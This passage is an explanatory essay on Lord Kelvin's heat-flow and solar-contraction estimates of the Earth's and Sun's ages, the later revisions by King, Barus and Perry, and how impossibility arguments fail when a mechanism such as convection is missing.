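# Kelvin's Age of the Earth and Impossibility Arguments Undone by Missing Mechanisms

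## The dispute over the Earth's age and the ideas needed to follow it

In April 1862 the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, used the flow of heat through rock to estimate how long ago the Earth had solidified from a molten state. He thought the answer probably lay between 20 million and 400 million years. In 1897 Thomson, by then Lord Kelvin, used better laboratory data on hot rock in *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* to narrow the range to more than 20 and less than 40 million years, and "probably much nearer 20 than 40". The modern figure, from *Age of the Earth* by the United States Geological Survey (USGS), is 4.54 billion years, give or take less than 1 percent. The top of the 1862 range was therefore too low by a factor of about 11, and the top of the 1897 range, despite the better data, by a factor of more than 100.

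Thomson became Baron Kelvin only in 1892, but writers usually call him Kelvin even when discussing his earlier life. His contemporaries widely regarded him as the greatest physicist of his age, according to the historian Joe Burchfield's *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975). He helped to formulate the second law of thermodynamics, held a chair at Glasgow for more than fifty years, and was knighted in 1866 for making the transatlantic telegraph cable work, as Linda Hall Library's *William Thomson, Lord Kelvin* (2019) recounts. He studied the Earth as a sideline throughout his life. At sixteen he won a university medal for an essay on its shape, and he was still correcting the manuscript in 1907, two months before he died. He did almost no fieldwork and often ignored the data that geologists had collected.

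None of that weakened Kelvin's authority much. Mark Twain called him "the highest authority in science now living" and thought people had to accept his view of the Earth's age. According to Burchfield, only a handful of investigators after 1870 defended an age very different from Kelvin's central figure of 100 million years, and almost nobody went above 500 million. Even John Perry, the former assistant who found the weak point in the argument in 1894, first tried to persuade Kelvin in private. When he published his criticism in 1895, he wrote that he had usually told friends it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation". Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter tell Perry's story in American Scientist (2007).

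### The geology Kelvin attacked

Before the eighteenth century, European scholars mostly dated the Earth by adding up the generations in Genesis. The best-known result, Bishop Ussher's, put the Creation in 4004 BC. In the 1770s, the French naturalist Buffon instead used the rate at which a hot Earth would cool to estimate an age of about 75,000 years. Kelvin's approach was the same in principle but very different in detail.

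British geologists instead more or less gave up on estimating the Earth's age in years. James Hutton, a Scottish gentleman-farmer and physician, argued in 1785 that the ordinary agents of geological change could have shaped the Earth's whole surface, given enough time. In the rocks he found "no vestige of a beginning, no prospect of an end". Burchfield reads this as the more modest claim that the time involved was too vast to calculate, though readers often took it as a denial that the Earth had ever begun.

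Charles Lyell gave the idea its standard form in *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830. He assumed that, apart from local variations, the forces acting on the Earth's surface had always been the same in kind and degree. Where other geologists explained changes by great floods or upheavals, he explained them by longer spans of time. William Whewell, one of his opponents, named this doctrine uniformitarianism. It holds that past changes came from causes like those now at work, and its strong form adds that those causes always worked at much the same intensity. Kelvin disputed the claim about intensity, though he accepted that the laws of nature are constant.

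Lyell himself was careful to call past time "indefinite" or "inconceivably vast". His followers often wrote "infinite" instead. A students' textbook by David Page, which Kelvin quoted with some relish, described time in 1859 as "an element to which we can set no bounds in the past". Kelvin also recalled a conversation of 1867 with the geologist Andrew Ramsay, after a lecture on how the scenery of Scotland had formed. How long did Ramsay allow for that history? Ramsay could suggest no limit. Kelvin tried a thousand million years on him, then ten thousand million, and Ramsay accepted both. (The second figure is more than twice the real age of the Earth. Geologists of the period were often as far out as Kelvin, as the American Scientist article points out, and sometimes further.)

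Kelvin's objection came from thermodynamics. The Earth loses heat every year, so the energy that drives volcanoes and earthquakes must be running down. In his 1862 paper, he compared the Earth to a warship that has been firing its guns for five hours without fresh supplies. The ship must have less gunpowder than when it started, whether or not it fired at an even rate. Lyell had suggested that a chemical cycle could replace the lost heat, with the Earth's own heat separating substances that could then recombine and give off heat again. Kelvin replied that such a cycle could no more keep itself going than a clock could wind itself.

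In *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), Thomson attacked the doctrine, which he defined as the view that the Earth's crust had stayed nearly as it is, in temperature and other properties, for "millions of millions of years". Thomas Henry Huxley, speaking for the geologists in 1869, doubted that any of them still held "absolute uniformitarianism". He thought most did not care whether the Earth was cooling, because they believed it had made no practical difference over the period that the strata record. Thomson replied in *Geological dynamics* that this indifference was exactly what had set popular geology against physics.

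Historians still disagree about whether Kelvin or the geologists had the better case. Leonard Wilson blames Kelvin for leaving a generation of geologists unsure of their principles, while R. H. Dott thinks Kelvin was basically right, because Lyell's unchanging Earth amounted to perpetual motion. Burchfield is closer to Dott but adds that Kelvin pushed the geologists too far the other way on the question of time. Burchfield's view seems fair. Kelvin was right that the Earth had a finite age and that physics could help constrain it, and geologists had largely accepted both points by the end of the nineteenth century.

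The main events of the dispute, in order:

- 1844: Kelvin, aged 19, publishes a note on the theory of heat that contains the germ of his method.
- 1846: He gives his inaugural dissertation at Glasgow on the age of the Earth, and reportedly burns the manuscript the same day.
- 1859: Charles Darwin publishes *On the Origin of Species*.
- 1862: Kelvin publishes his estimates for the Sun (March) and the Earth (April).
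- 1868: He calls publicly for "a great reform in geological speculation".
- 1869: Huxley replies for the geologists.
- 1895: Perry criticises Kelvin's assumptions in the journal *Nature*.
- 1896: Henri Becquerel discovers radioactivity.
- 1897: Kelvin settles on 20 to 40 million years.
- 1903: Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde find that radioactive decay releases heat.
- 1904: Ernest Rutherford lectures on radium and the Earth's age with Kelvin in the audience.
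- 1907: Kelvin dies.
- 1956: The geochemist Clair Patterson (1956), in *Age of meteorites and the earth*, dates both at 4.55 billion years, plus or minus 0.07 billion.

### How heat gets out of a turkey, a bottle and a planet

Conduction is the passage of heat through a material that does not itself move. England, Molnar and Richter explain it in their American Scientist article with a roast turkey that goes straight from the oven into a very good freezer. At first only the skin is cold. After about 5 minutes the outer centimetre has cooled and everything deeper is still at roasting temperature. To cool the outer 2 centimetres takes about 20 minutes. Twice the depth takes four times as long, and this holds for conduction generally:

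$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{\kappa}$$

Here $t$ is the time, $x$ the depth that the cooling has reached, and $\kappa$ the thermal diffusivity of the material.

Thermal diffusivity measures how fast temperature differences even out in a material. It equals the conductivity (how readily heat passes through) divided by the heat capacity per unit volume (how much heat a given volume stores per degree). If one edge of an iron pan is over a flame, the far edge is soon too hot to touch, but the far end of a brick of the same size stays cool much longer because brick has a lower diffusivity. Kelvin used 400 square feet per year for average rock, so by the formula above, heat takes about a year to travel through 20 feet of rock, a century for 200 feet, and 70,000 years for a mile.

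We can also work out how long the turkey has been in the freezer from the temperature gradient at its surface. If the oven and the freezer are 200 degrees Celsius apart, the temperature rises with depth through the outer layer of meat by 20 degrees per millimetre after 5 minutes, by 10 after 20 minutes, and by 5 after 80 minutes.

The geothermal gradient is the rate at which temperature rises with depth below the Earth's surface, and it is why deep mines are warm. The measurements Kelvin had in 1862 ranged from 1 degree Fahrenheit in 110 feet to 1 degree in 15 feet. He adopted the usual rough average of 1 degree in 50 feet, or about 36 degrees Celsius per kilometre.

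Convection is the transfer of heat by moving material. If the turkey were a bottle of hot cider the same size, heat could only conduct through the solid glass, but the cider would churn and keep bringing hot liquid to the inside of the glass. The gradient across the glass would stay steep for a very long time, so anyone who dated the bottle by the turkey rule would think it had gone into the freezer far more recently than it had. Rock can also convect. The mantle, the layer about 2,900 kilometres thick between the Earth's crust and its core, is as rigid as steel over a human lifetime but flows over millions of years.

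Kelvin knew what convection was. In his 1862 paper, he contrasted "the extreme slowness of true thermal conduction" with the power of currents in a fluid, and he used those currents to work out how the molten Earth had cooled before it solidified. He did not think that anything like them continued afterwards.

### Arguments that something cannot be so

According to the American Scientist article, all of Kelvin's arguments about the Earth's age rest on the conservation of energy and on the assumptions that the planet is rigid, that its physical properties are the same throughout, and that neither the Earth nor the Sun has an undiscovered source of energy.

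An impossibility argument concludes that something cannot be so, or cannot be done, because a model of the situation rules it out. It is usually based on a law that nobody disputes and some measured quantities. The conclusion follows only if the model already includes every cause that could change the answer. This further premise, which people often leave unstated, is the completeness assumption.

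Kelvin's short paper of 1865, whose central passage he read out again in 1897, makes an impossibility argument from the conservation of energy and the measured amount of heat that escapes through the crust each year. If heat had escaped at anything like that rate for 20 billion years, the total would have been more than enough to melt a mass of rock as big as the Earth, so the crust cannot have stayed nearly unchanged all that time. Kelvin stated his completeness assumption explicitly, writing that no hypothesis about chemical action, a fluid interior, the effects of pressure or strange substances deep down had "the smallest vestige of probability" of saving the doctrine that it had.

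Kelvin's conclusion was true, since the Earth has not existed for 20 billion years, let alone in a steady state. But three years earlier he had used the same law and the same sort of measurement to derive a false upper limit on the Earth's age. An argument of this form can therefore be sound or unsound, depending on how much its conclusion relies on no mechanism being missing. Some people now use similar arguments, based on theorems or test results, to claim that AI systems of the current design can never do certain things.

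Kelvin's estimate of 20 to 400 million years allowed for doubt about how steeply temperature rises with depth and how readily rock conducts heat. This is parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the numbers that go into a model. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right causes and structure, and a range of input values cannot account for it.

A committee of the US National Research Council, in a 2012 report for the National Academies, used a falling ball to illustrate both an uncertain parameter and a missing mechanism. Somebody wants to predict how long a bowling ball takes to drop 100 metres, but has a tower only 60 metres high and knows only that the acceleration due to gravity, $g$, is between 8 and 12 metres per second per second. Timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres narrows the range for $g$, and therefore the range for the prediction. The model also leaves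 out air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but does matter for a basketball. No value of $g$, however precise, will correct the resulting error.

Extra data can even make the mistake harder to notice. In Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a teaching text for physicists, a simulated 1-kilogram ball falls for one second against strong drag. With the text's numbers, it ends up moving at about 4.8 metres per second, while a model without drag predicts 9.8. A student who fits the drag-free model to the ball's height, then adds its velocity, then its acceleration, gets an ever narrower range for $g$ around a wrong value. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025), which reports the same test, describes the estimates as "both incorrect and overconfident". *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) analyses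 measurements of a real basketball, which barely depart from the drag-free model at the start of the fall but do so increasingly as the ball speeds up, so measurements from the start alone would show little wrong with the model.

Kelvin's ages for the Sun and the Earth were wrong for different reasons. For the Sun, he left out a source of energy that was then unknown, nuclear fusion. For the Earth, he chiefly left out convection, and adding radioactive heat to that calculation barely changes the result. The popular story, which Linda Hall Library repeats, is that radioactivity proved Kelvin's calculation wrong by revealing a source of heat he had not counted. This is half right, because he did miss a source of energy in the Sun, and radioactive decay did give later scientists a clock for the Earth.

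## Theory: Kelvin's calculation from the flow of heat through rock

Kelvin dated the Earth from the temperature gradient just under its surface, using mathematics from Joseph Fourier's *Théorie analytique de la chaleur* (1822). He wanted to know when the Earth first had a solid surface. How its matter had come together before then made no difference to the calculation.

### The formula

Suppose a very deep block of rock starts at a uniform temperature, and its upper surface then suddenly drops to a lower temperature and stays there. Let $T$ be the initial temperature of the rock above that of the cooled surface, $x$ the depth, and $t$ the time since the cooling began. Let $v$ be the temperature at depth $x$ and time $t$, also measured above that of the cooled surface.

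Heat flows from hot rock to cold at a rate proportional to the gradient. A thin layer somewhere in the block gains heat from the hotter rock below it and loses heat to the cooler rock above. If the gradient is the same on both sides, gain and loss balance and the layer stays as it is. If the gradient is steeper above the layer than below, the layer loses more than it gains and cools. Fourier's equation for this is

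$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the thermal diffusivity. The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes, and the second derivative on the right measures how much the gradient changes with depth.

Thomson did not have to solve this from scratch, because Fourier had already solved a closely related case. Imagine a solid that extends for ever in all directions, hot on one side of a flat plane and cold on the other. Whatever heat the hot half loses, the cold half gains, so the plane itself stays midway between the two starting temperatures for ever. The hot half therefore cools exactly as a block would whose surface stayed at a fixed temperature. The solution is

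$$v = \frac{2T}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_0^{x/(2\sqrt{\kappa t})} e^{-z^2}\,dz$$

where $z$ is only the variable of integration. Depth and time come in only through the ratio $x/\sqrt{\kappa t}$, which is the turkey rule again.

To get the gradient at any depth, we differentiate with respect to $x$:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}}\; e^{-x^2/(4\kappa t)}$$

At the surface $x$ is zero and the exponential equals 1. Writing $G$ for the gradient there, we have

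$$G = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\pi\kappa t}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad t = \frac{T^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}$$

The second form is Kelvin's clock.

The Earth differs from this ideal block in several ways. It is round, but Kelvin showed that this hardly matters, because even after 1,000 million years the cooling would not be noticeable below 568 miles, a fairly thin layer on a globe 8,000 miles across. The Earth's surface also did not cool instantly, but Kelvin argued that melted rock under an open sky crusts over and becomes cool enough to walk on within weeks at most, which is negligible in a calculation about millions of years. A third difference, that the Earth was once liquid, was more serious.

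### The numbers

Kelvin estimated the diffusivity, $\kappa$, from seasonal changes in underground temperature. Summer warmth weakens as it moves down through the ground and arrives later at greater depths, and both effects depend on the diffusivity. *Thermal Conductivity Through the Nineteenth Century* (Narasimhan, 2010) describes how Kelvin used 13 years of underground temperatures, recorded at Edinburgh by the physicist James David Forbes, to calculate values for sand, sandstone and trap rock (a dark volcanic rock). His average was 400 square feet per year. In rock with that diffusivity, the difference between summer and winter temperatures shrinks to about 37 percent of its size with every 11 feet of depth.

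For $G$ he took the usual 1 degree Fahrenheit in 50 feet. For $T$ he needed the temperature at which rock melts, and here he had little to go on. Thomson gave 7,000°F as close to the general assumption and 10,000°F as "an extremely high estimate". With the lower figure,

$$t = \frac{7{,}000^2 \times 50^2}{\pi \times 400} \approx 97.5 \text{ million years}$$

which he printed as 98 million, probably because he had rounded along the way. The higher figure gives 199 million, which he printed as 200 million.

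The gradient would have been much steeper when the Earth was young. For a cooling of 7,000 degrees, Kelvin found that the temperature would rise by 2 degrees per foot of depth after 10,000 years, a tenth of a degree after 4 million years and a fiftieth after 100 million. He concluded that heat from below could not have warmed the general climate after the first 10,000 years or so, although it might have affected plant roots for 3 or 4 million. He also thought that the steeper early gradient helped explain why old rocks are so often baked, folded and broken, which was part of his dispute with the uniformitarians.

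In 1893 the American geologist Clarence King tabulated the temperatures inside such an Earth for an age of 100 million years and a starting temperature of 3,900°C, close to Kelvin's 7,000°F. The rock is at 726°C at a depth of 12 miles, 2,543°C at 50 miles and 3,658°C at 100 miles. From 200 miles down to the centre, it is still at the starting temperature. In this model, nearly all of the Earth's original heat remains inside and can reach the surface only by conduction.

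### How much the answer moves

The age is proportional to the square of the starting temperature and inversely proportional to the square of the gradient, so an error of a factor of two in either changes the age by a factor of four. Halving the diffusivity only doubles the age. In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at Kelvin's values.

| Input changed | Value | Age in millions of years |
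|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000°F, 1°F in 50 feet, 400 square feet per year | 98 |
| Starting temperature | 10,000°F | 199 |
| Starting temperature | 3,600°F (2,000°C) | 26 |
| Gradient | 1°F in 110 feet, the gentlest Kelvin knew of | 472 |
| Gradient | 1°F in 15 feet, the steepest | 9 |
| Diffusivity | the range among the three Edinburgh rocks | about 50 to 150 |

Kelvin's published range of 20 to 400 million years is thus a little narrower than the measured gradients alone would give. He gave no separate calculation for either limit, but he argued that there would be more underground heat than there is if the Earth had solidified less than 20 million years ago, and that the gradient would be smaller than any observed if it had solidified more than 400 million years ago. The formula roughly agrees. For an initial temperature of 7,000°F, it gives a gradient of 1 degree in 23 feet after 20 million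 years and 1 degree in 101 feet after 400 million. It was reasonable to give the most extreme measurements less weight, because local conditions can distort them. King later mentioned leftover volcanic heat as a cause of high readings and nearby bodies of cold water as a cause of low ones.

No believable set of inputs could have given Kelvin the true age of 4.54 billion years. He would have needed a starting temperature of almost 48,000°F if he changed that input alone. If he changed only the gradient, he would have needed 1 degree in about 340 feet, which is about a third as steep as the gentlest on record. If he changed only the diffusivity, he would have needed rock that evens out its temperature more than 40 times more slowly than the rock at Edinburgh. Even the best modern values for all three inputs give only 24 to 96 million years, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and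 the Age of the Earth* (2007).

Kelvin wrote in 1862 that "we are very ignorant" of how great heat alters the conductivity and specific heat of rock (the heat needed to warm a given mass by one degree), and of how much heat rock gives off as it freezes. Because of these doubts, which concerned the model's parameters rather than the model itself, he allowed "very wide limits".

### Why he ruled out a source of heat inside the Earth

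The calculation assumes that the heat the Earth now loses is left over from its beginning. If something inside the Earth were making new heat, the gradient could stay steep indefinitely and would be of little use for estimating the Earth's age. Kelvin accepted that the Earth might be losing heat without getting colder if it was using up some store of energy instead, and he thought that such a store "could scarcely be other than chemical".

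He then asked what the chemical process would have to be like. Local reactions would have been a fair explanation if the temperature had risen with depth in only a few places, but it rose everywhere that anyone had looked. The reaction would therefore have to be a kind of slow burning at some great depth under the whole surface of the globe, creeping inwards as each layer used up its fuel. Thomson called this "extremely improbable", although it could not "be pronounced to be absolutely impossible". He preferred to treat the Earth as a warm, chemically inert body that was cooling, because this was the "less hypothetical view".

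Another rival explanation came from the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who had suggested that the rocks were still warm because the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin could test this by using his own formula to calculate how hot the region must have been. If the Earth had left it 1,250 years ago, the region need only have been 25°F warmer than the Earth's surface is now. If it had left 5,000 years ago, the difference would have been 50°F. Both conflict with recorded history. A departure 20,000 years ago would require a difference of 100°F, and any earlier date would require more. That much heat would have killed every plant and animal, but the fossil record shows no such break. This was a very good use of the method, and it probably helps explain why Kelvin trusted it.

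The case against chemical heat was weaker. Kelvin had no measurement that excluded it, only his judgment that the known alternatives were far-fetched. In an 1883 note he added another possible source of heat, tidal friction inside the Earth if the Earth were partly or wholly viscous, but he did not change his conclusion. He missed radioactive decay, but including it would hardly have changed his answer.

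### Why he thought the Earth was solid

The other premise, that the Earth was solid and hot all through when its surface began to cool, did more damage. Kelvin's formula depended on it, but he believed that the Earth had once been molten, at least on the outside. If a thin crust had formed over a deep ocean of lava, the Earth would have cooled like the bottle of cider, and the formula would not apply. Most geologists assumed the Earth had this structure, because a liquid interior made volcanoes and earthquakes easy to explain.

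Kelvin argued that such a crust could never have formed. The German chemist Gustav Bischof had found by experiment that melted granite, slate and trachyte (a volcanic rock) all shrink by about 20 percent when they solidify, whereas water expands when it freezes. A crust of solid rock would therefore be denser than the lava under it and would not float as ice does on a pond. Kelvin thought that a shell of granite 50 or 100 feet thick around the whole globe could not last "many minutes" before some part bent, cracked and let the lava flood out over it. The pieces would sink, and more crust would form and sink, until the sunken slabs had built up a honeycombed skeleton from the bottom of the lava ocean to the top. A lasting surface could form and begin to cool only then, when nearly everything beneath it was solid and close to its melting point. Kelvin believed that the lava left in the honeycomb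 would be enough to account for volcanoes and earthquakes.

He wanted more experiments on this "most important point", and later ones supported him. Carl Barus, a physicist at the United States Geological Survey, found that solid crystalline diabase (a dark rock much like basalt) is 14 percent denser than the same rock melted. In 1897 Kelvin used Barus's data to describe the last stage of the process in some detail. He estimated that a lava ocean 40 kilometres deep would fill up in about twelve years under a "snow shower" of sinking crystals. The estimate relied partly on a guess about the heat that rock gives off as it crystallises.

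There was separate evidence that the Earth is solid now. In *On the Rigidity of the Earth*, Kelvin (William Thomson) took up an argument by William Hopkins, his mathematics coach at Cambridge. The Earth's axis swings slowly round like that of a leaning top (precession) and nods slightly as it goes (nutation). Hopkins had argued that a thin shell full of liquid would not move as the Earth does. Kelvin later concluded, according to Geikie's *Text-Book of Geology* (1902), that precession and nutation do not settle whether the interior is fluid, although the case against a thin crust over a vast liquid interior still stood.

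Kelvin found a better argument in the tides. The Moon and the Sun pull on the rock of the Earth as well as on the sea. If the rock gave way as easily as water, land and sea would rise and fall together and nobody on the shore would notice a tide. In August 1871 The Spectator reported a British Association committee's finding that a shell of rock 50 miles thick around melted matter would yield to the tide almost as freely as a liquid. The committee also found that even a globe of solid glass would yield like india rubber. The Earth had to be stiffer than that. In 1862 Kelvin had already judged it stiffer than glass, and probably stiffer than steel.

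Kelvin was right about this too, but the tidal evidence showed only how the Earth responds to a pull that reverses within hours. His calculation assumed that rock does not flow over tens of millions of years, which the tidal measurements could not test. Even steel, which is stiff under a brief load, can creep under a steady one. Kelvin had good grounds for each step in his argument that the Earth is solid, but he then assumed that heat could move through a solid Earth only by conduction.

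### Better data and a smaller range

Kelvin returned to the problem for the rest of his life, and Burchfield lists his estimates. By 1868 Kelvin allowed no more than 100 million years for life on Earth, if not for the Earth itself. In 1876 he accepted at most 50 million for the Earth, and in 1881 between 20 and 50 million. Geologists had more or less got used to 100 million, and they resented the later cuts. A newspaper article, *Geological Time*, quotes the Scottish geologist Archibald Geikie's complaint that the physicists were as "remorseless as Lear's daughters" and had reduced their grant of years "by successive slices".

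The last reduction in the estimated age came from laboratory measurements. In the early 1880s King set up a laboratory with the Geological Survey, where Barus began to measure properties of rock at high temperatures that Kelvin had said he did not know. Diabase from Jersey City melted at about 1,170 degrees Celsius, less than a third of the 3,871 degrees (7,000°F) that Kelvin had assumed. Pressure raises the melting point, and Barus, in *The Relation of Melting Point to Pressure in Case of Igneous Rock*, put the rise at about 0.025 degrees for each atmosphere. He calculated this from the change in volume on melting and the heat absorbed, using a standard law of thermodynamics, rather than by melting rock under pressure. He was reassured that the result fell within the range already known for substances such as wax and paraffin.

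In *The Age of the Earth* (1893), King used these results to build a new test. He drew a line showing the melting point of diabase at each depth, assuming that it rose linearly with pressure. On the same chart, he drew Kelvin's temperature curves for Earths of various ages and starting temperatures. Wherever a curve ran above the line, the rock at that depth would be liquid. Since the tides showed that the Earth has no thick liquid layer, King could reject any curve that implied one.

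Kelvin's preferred curve, for an Earth that started at 3,900 degrees Celsius and cooled for 100 million years, failed King's test because it left 200 miles of melted rock beneath a crust 26 miles thick. King worked out that this Earth would need about 600 million years to freeze completely. By then its surface gradient would have fallen to 1°F in 124 feet, far below the British Association's average of 1 in 64 and below even the lowest inland reading he accepted, 1 in 75. No age therefore worked for a start that hot. A start at 1,741 degrees, then the accepted melting point of platinum, passed the test with an age of 20 million years. King put the highest admissible start at about 1,950 degrees, with an age of 24 million years, and concluded that there was "no warrant" for anything older.

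King's figure of 24 million years seems to contain a mistake. He calculated that an Earth starting at 1,950 degrees would take 15 million years to reach a gradient of 1 in 50.6, then added up to 9 million more for it to freeze through. But the age is proportional to the square of the starting temperature, and 1,950 is half of Kelvin's 3,900, so the first figure should have been a quarter of Kelvin's 100 million years, or 25 million. King's rule also allowed the gradient to fall as far as 1 in 64, which would take about 40 million years by Kelvin's formula. Correcting the mistake would have raised King's limit by two-thirds, but the limit would still have been too low by a factor of more than 100.

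Kelvin accepted King's result in a letter of March 1895, reproduced in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. (The digitised text twice misprints King's figure as 34 million, but also quotes his correct figure of "about twenty-four millions".) Kelvin explained there, and again in 1897, that even in 1862 he would have thought a melting point between 1,000 and 2,000 degrees Celsius more probable. He had used the higher figure because he was "most anxious" not to make the Earth too young. Changing only the melting point, to 1,200 degrees, would have cut his estimate from 100 million years to less than 10 million. Allowing for the effect of pressure on melting raised the estimate again, and his own longer calculation, in which the specific heat of rock increased with temperature, did not lead him to differ much from King. He therefore arrived at a final range of 20 to 40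 million years.

The melting point Kelvin used in 1862 was too high, which raised his estimate of the Earth's age and partly made up for what was missing from the model. Barus's better value removed this compensation, so the estimate became more precise but less accurate. The new estimate also seemed safer because it agreed with the age of the Sun, which Kelvin and others then put at about 15 or 20 million years. King thought this agreement threw "the burden of proof" on anyone who argued for an older Earth.

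### What King and Kelvin said about movement and conductivity

King came close to the missing mechanism, which was convection in solid rock. Another of Kelvin's arguments for a young Earth assumed that the planet had kept its shape since it solidified. King rejected it because geologists could see that solid rock gives way under slow stresses. He pointed out that rock stiff enough to prevent a sudden tidal bulge of five feet could still move five miles if it moved slowly. But when he turned to heat, he considered convection only in molten rock, and treated it as a small correction that would speed up the cooling and slightly reduce the estimate of the Earth's age. It does not seem to have occurred to him that solid rock might also carry heat as it flowed.

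The other open question was how well hot rock conducts heat. King expected rock to conduct less well in the hot layers below the surface, and thought this would raise the estimate of the Earth's age. In his 1895 letter, Kelvin cited some evidence that conductivity falls as rock gets hotter. Robert Weber's experiments had found almost no change with temperature for basalt and marble, but a fall of 19 percent per 100 degrees for quartz and 44 percent for rock salt. Kelvin's own first trials with slate and sandstone also pointed to a fall. However, he believed that poorer conduction at depth would lower the estimate of the Earth's age.

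Kelvin was right on this point. If deep rock conducts heat less readily than rock near the surface, the surface layers cool sooner and the gradient falls to its present value in less time. If heat moves more readily at depth, the gradient stays steep for longer and the Earth can be much older than the formula implies. Perry had made this second point to Kelvin a few months earlier. Kelvin replied in the 1895 letter with measurements of conductivity, which could show only how well heat passes through rock that does not move.

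## Theory: the age of the Sun and the slowing of the Earth's rotation

Kelvin had two more arguments against a very old Earth, one from the Sun's heat and one from the Earth's spin. The argument from the Sun did not depend on the properties of rock. Even if the Earth had solidified long before the date Kelvin calculated from its heat flow, plants and animals could have lived on it only while the Sun was shining, and geologists and biologists cared most about that shorter period.

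In 1833 the astronomer John Herschel admitted that he and his colleagues were "completely at a loss" about what kept the Sun hot. *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016) explains how the law of conservation of energy, which physicists worked out in the 1840s, changed the question. If heat is a form of energy, the Sun must be using up a store of it, and the size of the store and the rate of loss determine how long it will last. The French physicist Claude Pouillet had already measured the rate in 1838 from the warmth of sunlight at the Earth's surface.

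### Coal, meteors and shrinkage

Ordinary fuel would burn out far too soon. Croll (1877), in *On the Probable Origin and Age of the Sun*, calculated that a Sun of solid coal would have to burn about 1,500 pounds an hour on every square foot of its surface, and would be gone in less than 5,000 years. Kelvin put the limit at 3,000 years for the most energetic chemical reaction he knew. A hot Sun with no source of new heat would also cool too quickly. The German physician Julius Robert Mayer, one of the discoverers of energy conservation, estimated in 1848 that it would cool by 1.8 degrees Celsius a year, or 9,000 degrees in 5,000 years.

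Mayer proposed that meteors constantly fall into the Sun and keep it hot. A meteor would hit the Sun at hundreds of kilometres a second, and he calculated that the impact would produce 4,600 to 9,200 times as much heat as burning the same mass of coal. The Scottish engineer John James Waterston had the same idea independently in 1853, and Kelvin adopted it from him. In Kelvin's version, meteors totalling about one Earth mass had to fall into the Sun every 47 years.

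James (1982), in *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862*, describes how Kelvin argued in April 1854 that meteors supply the Sun's heat. Kelvin considered leftover heat, chemical reactions and meteors, showed that the first two failed, and concluded that the third must be right. He wrote that it was the only one of "all conceivable causes" that we know from independent evidence to exist. But his list was incomplete. Waterston's 1853 paper had also proposed that the Sun produces heat by shrinking under its own weight. Hermann Helmholtz, a German professor of physiology, had proposed much the same thing in a lecture two months before Kelvin spoke.

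The meteor theory soon conflicted with astronomical observations. Meteors from outside the solar system would add to the Sun's mass and, by Mayer's reckoning, shorten the year by three-eighths to three-quarters of a second annually, which astronomers would have noticed. Kelvin's friend George Stokes pointed this out, so Kelvin placed the supply of meteors inside the Earth's orbit instead, but there they would have disturbed Mercury. In 1860 he calculated that Mercury should have strayed by 8.5 seconds of arc over 150 years, and the French astronomer Urbain Leverrier had tracked it too closely to miss that. The meteors could not be much closer to the Sun either, because comets had passed within an eighth of a solar radius of its surface without noticeably slowing down.

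By 1861 Kelvin had switched to Helmholtz's theory, which he had rejected seven years earlier. In Kelvin's version, the matter that formed the Sun had fallen together long ago and become very hot, and the Sun had been cooling and shrinking ever since. It shrank too slowly for anyone to have seen. In an 1887 lecture, which MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* reprints, he put the rate at 35 metres a year, or one ten-thousandth of the radius in 2,000 years.

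### Working the estimate

Matter releases energy when it falls together under gravity, as a falling weight does. For a ball of mass $M$ and radius $R$, the amount is of the order of $GM^2/R$, where $G$ is the constant in Newton's law of gravity. Kelvin gave the Sun a radius of 697,000 kilometres and a mean density 1.4 times that of water, which together imply a mass of $1.99 \times 10^{30}$ kilograms. Erber (2019), in *Concerning Energy*, gives the Sun's output, $L$, as about $3.86 \times 10^{26}$ watts. To find how long the energy would last, we divide one by the other:

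$$t \sim \frac{GM^2}{RL} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11} \times (1.99\times10^{30})^2}{6.97\times10^{8} \times 3.86\times10^{26}} \approx 9.8\times10^{14}\ \text{seconds} \approx 31\ \text{million years}$$

*How the Sun Shines* (Bahcall, 2000) describes Kelvin's reasoning in this form and gives an age of 30 million years. For a ball of uniform density, the energy released is exactly three-fifths of $GM^2/R$, which reduces the age to about 19 million years. A Sun with a denser centre would have released more energy, because more of its matter would have fallen further.

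The formula also shows how the Sun's size would have changed. The energy released is proportional to $1/R$, so a large Sun must shrink far more than a small one to release the same amount of heat. Kelvin calculated that the Sun had radiated 15 million years' worth of heat since it was four times its present width. After radiating another 20 million years' worth, it would be half its present width and about as dense as lead, and he doubted that it could keep shrinking freely after that.

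In 1887 Kelvin started from Pouillet's measurement of sunlight, which implied a solar output within 10 percent of the modern figure and an age of 20 million years. He then adopted newer but less accurate measurements by the American astronomer Samuel Langley, which were 1.7 times as high and reduced the age to 12 million years. Kelvin still thought up to 20 million years possible, because the Sun might have a dense centre or might have shone less brightly in the past, but he called it "exceedingly rash" to assume any more. These adjustments are small compared with the Sun's true age of about 4.6 billion years. For contraction to last that long, the Sun would have to be nearly 150 times dimmer than it is.

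### The limits of 1862 and "sources now unknown to us"

In 1854 Kelvin used the meteoric theory to calculate that the Sun could hardly have shone for much more than 32,000 years. Contraction allowed far more time. In *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* (1862), he estimated that the Sun had begun with at least 10 million times its present yearly output of heat, and possibly 50 or 100 million times if its centre was dense enough. He also thought the Sun had been hotter in the past and so had lost heat faster. He concluded that it had most probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

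In the next sentence, Kelvin wrote that people could not expect enough light and heat to live on for many million years longer "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in ...". He applied this condition only to the Sun's future, not to its past, though it is easy to read it as a warning that his whole estimate might be wrong.

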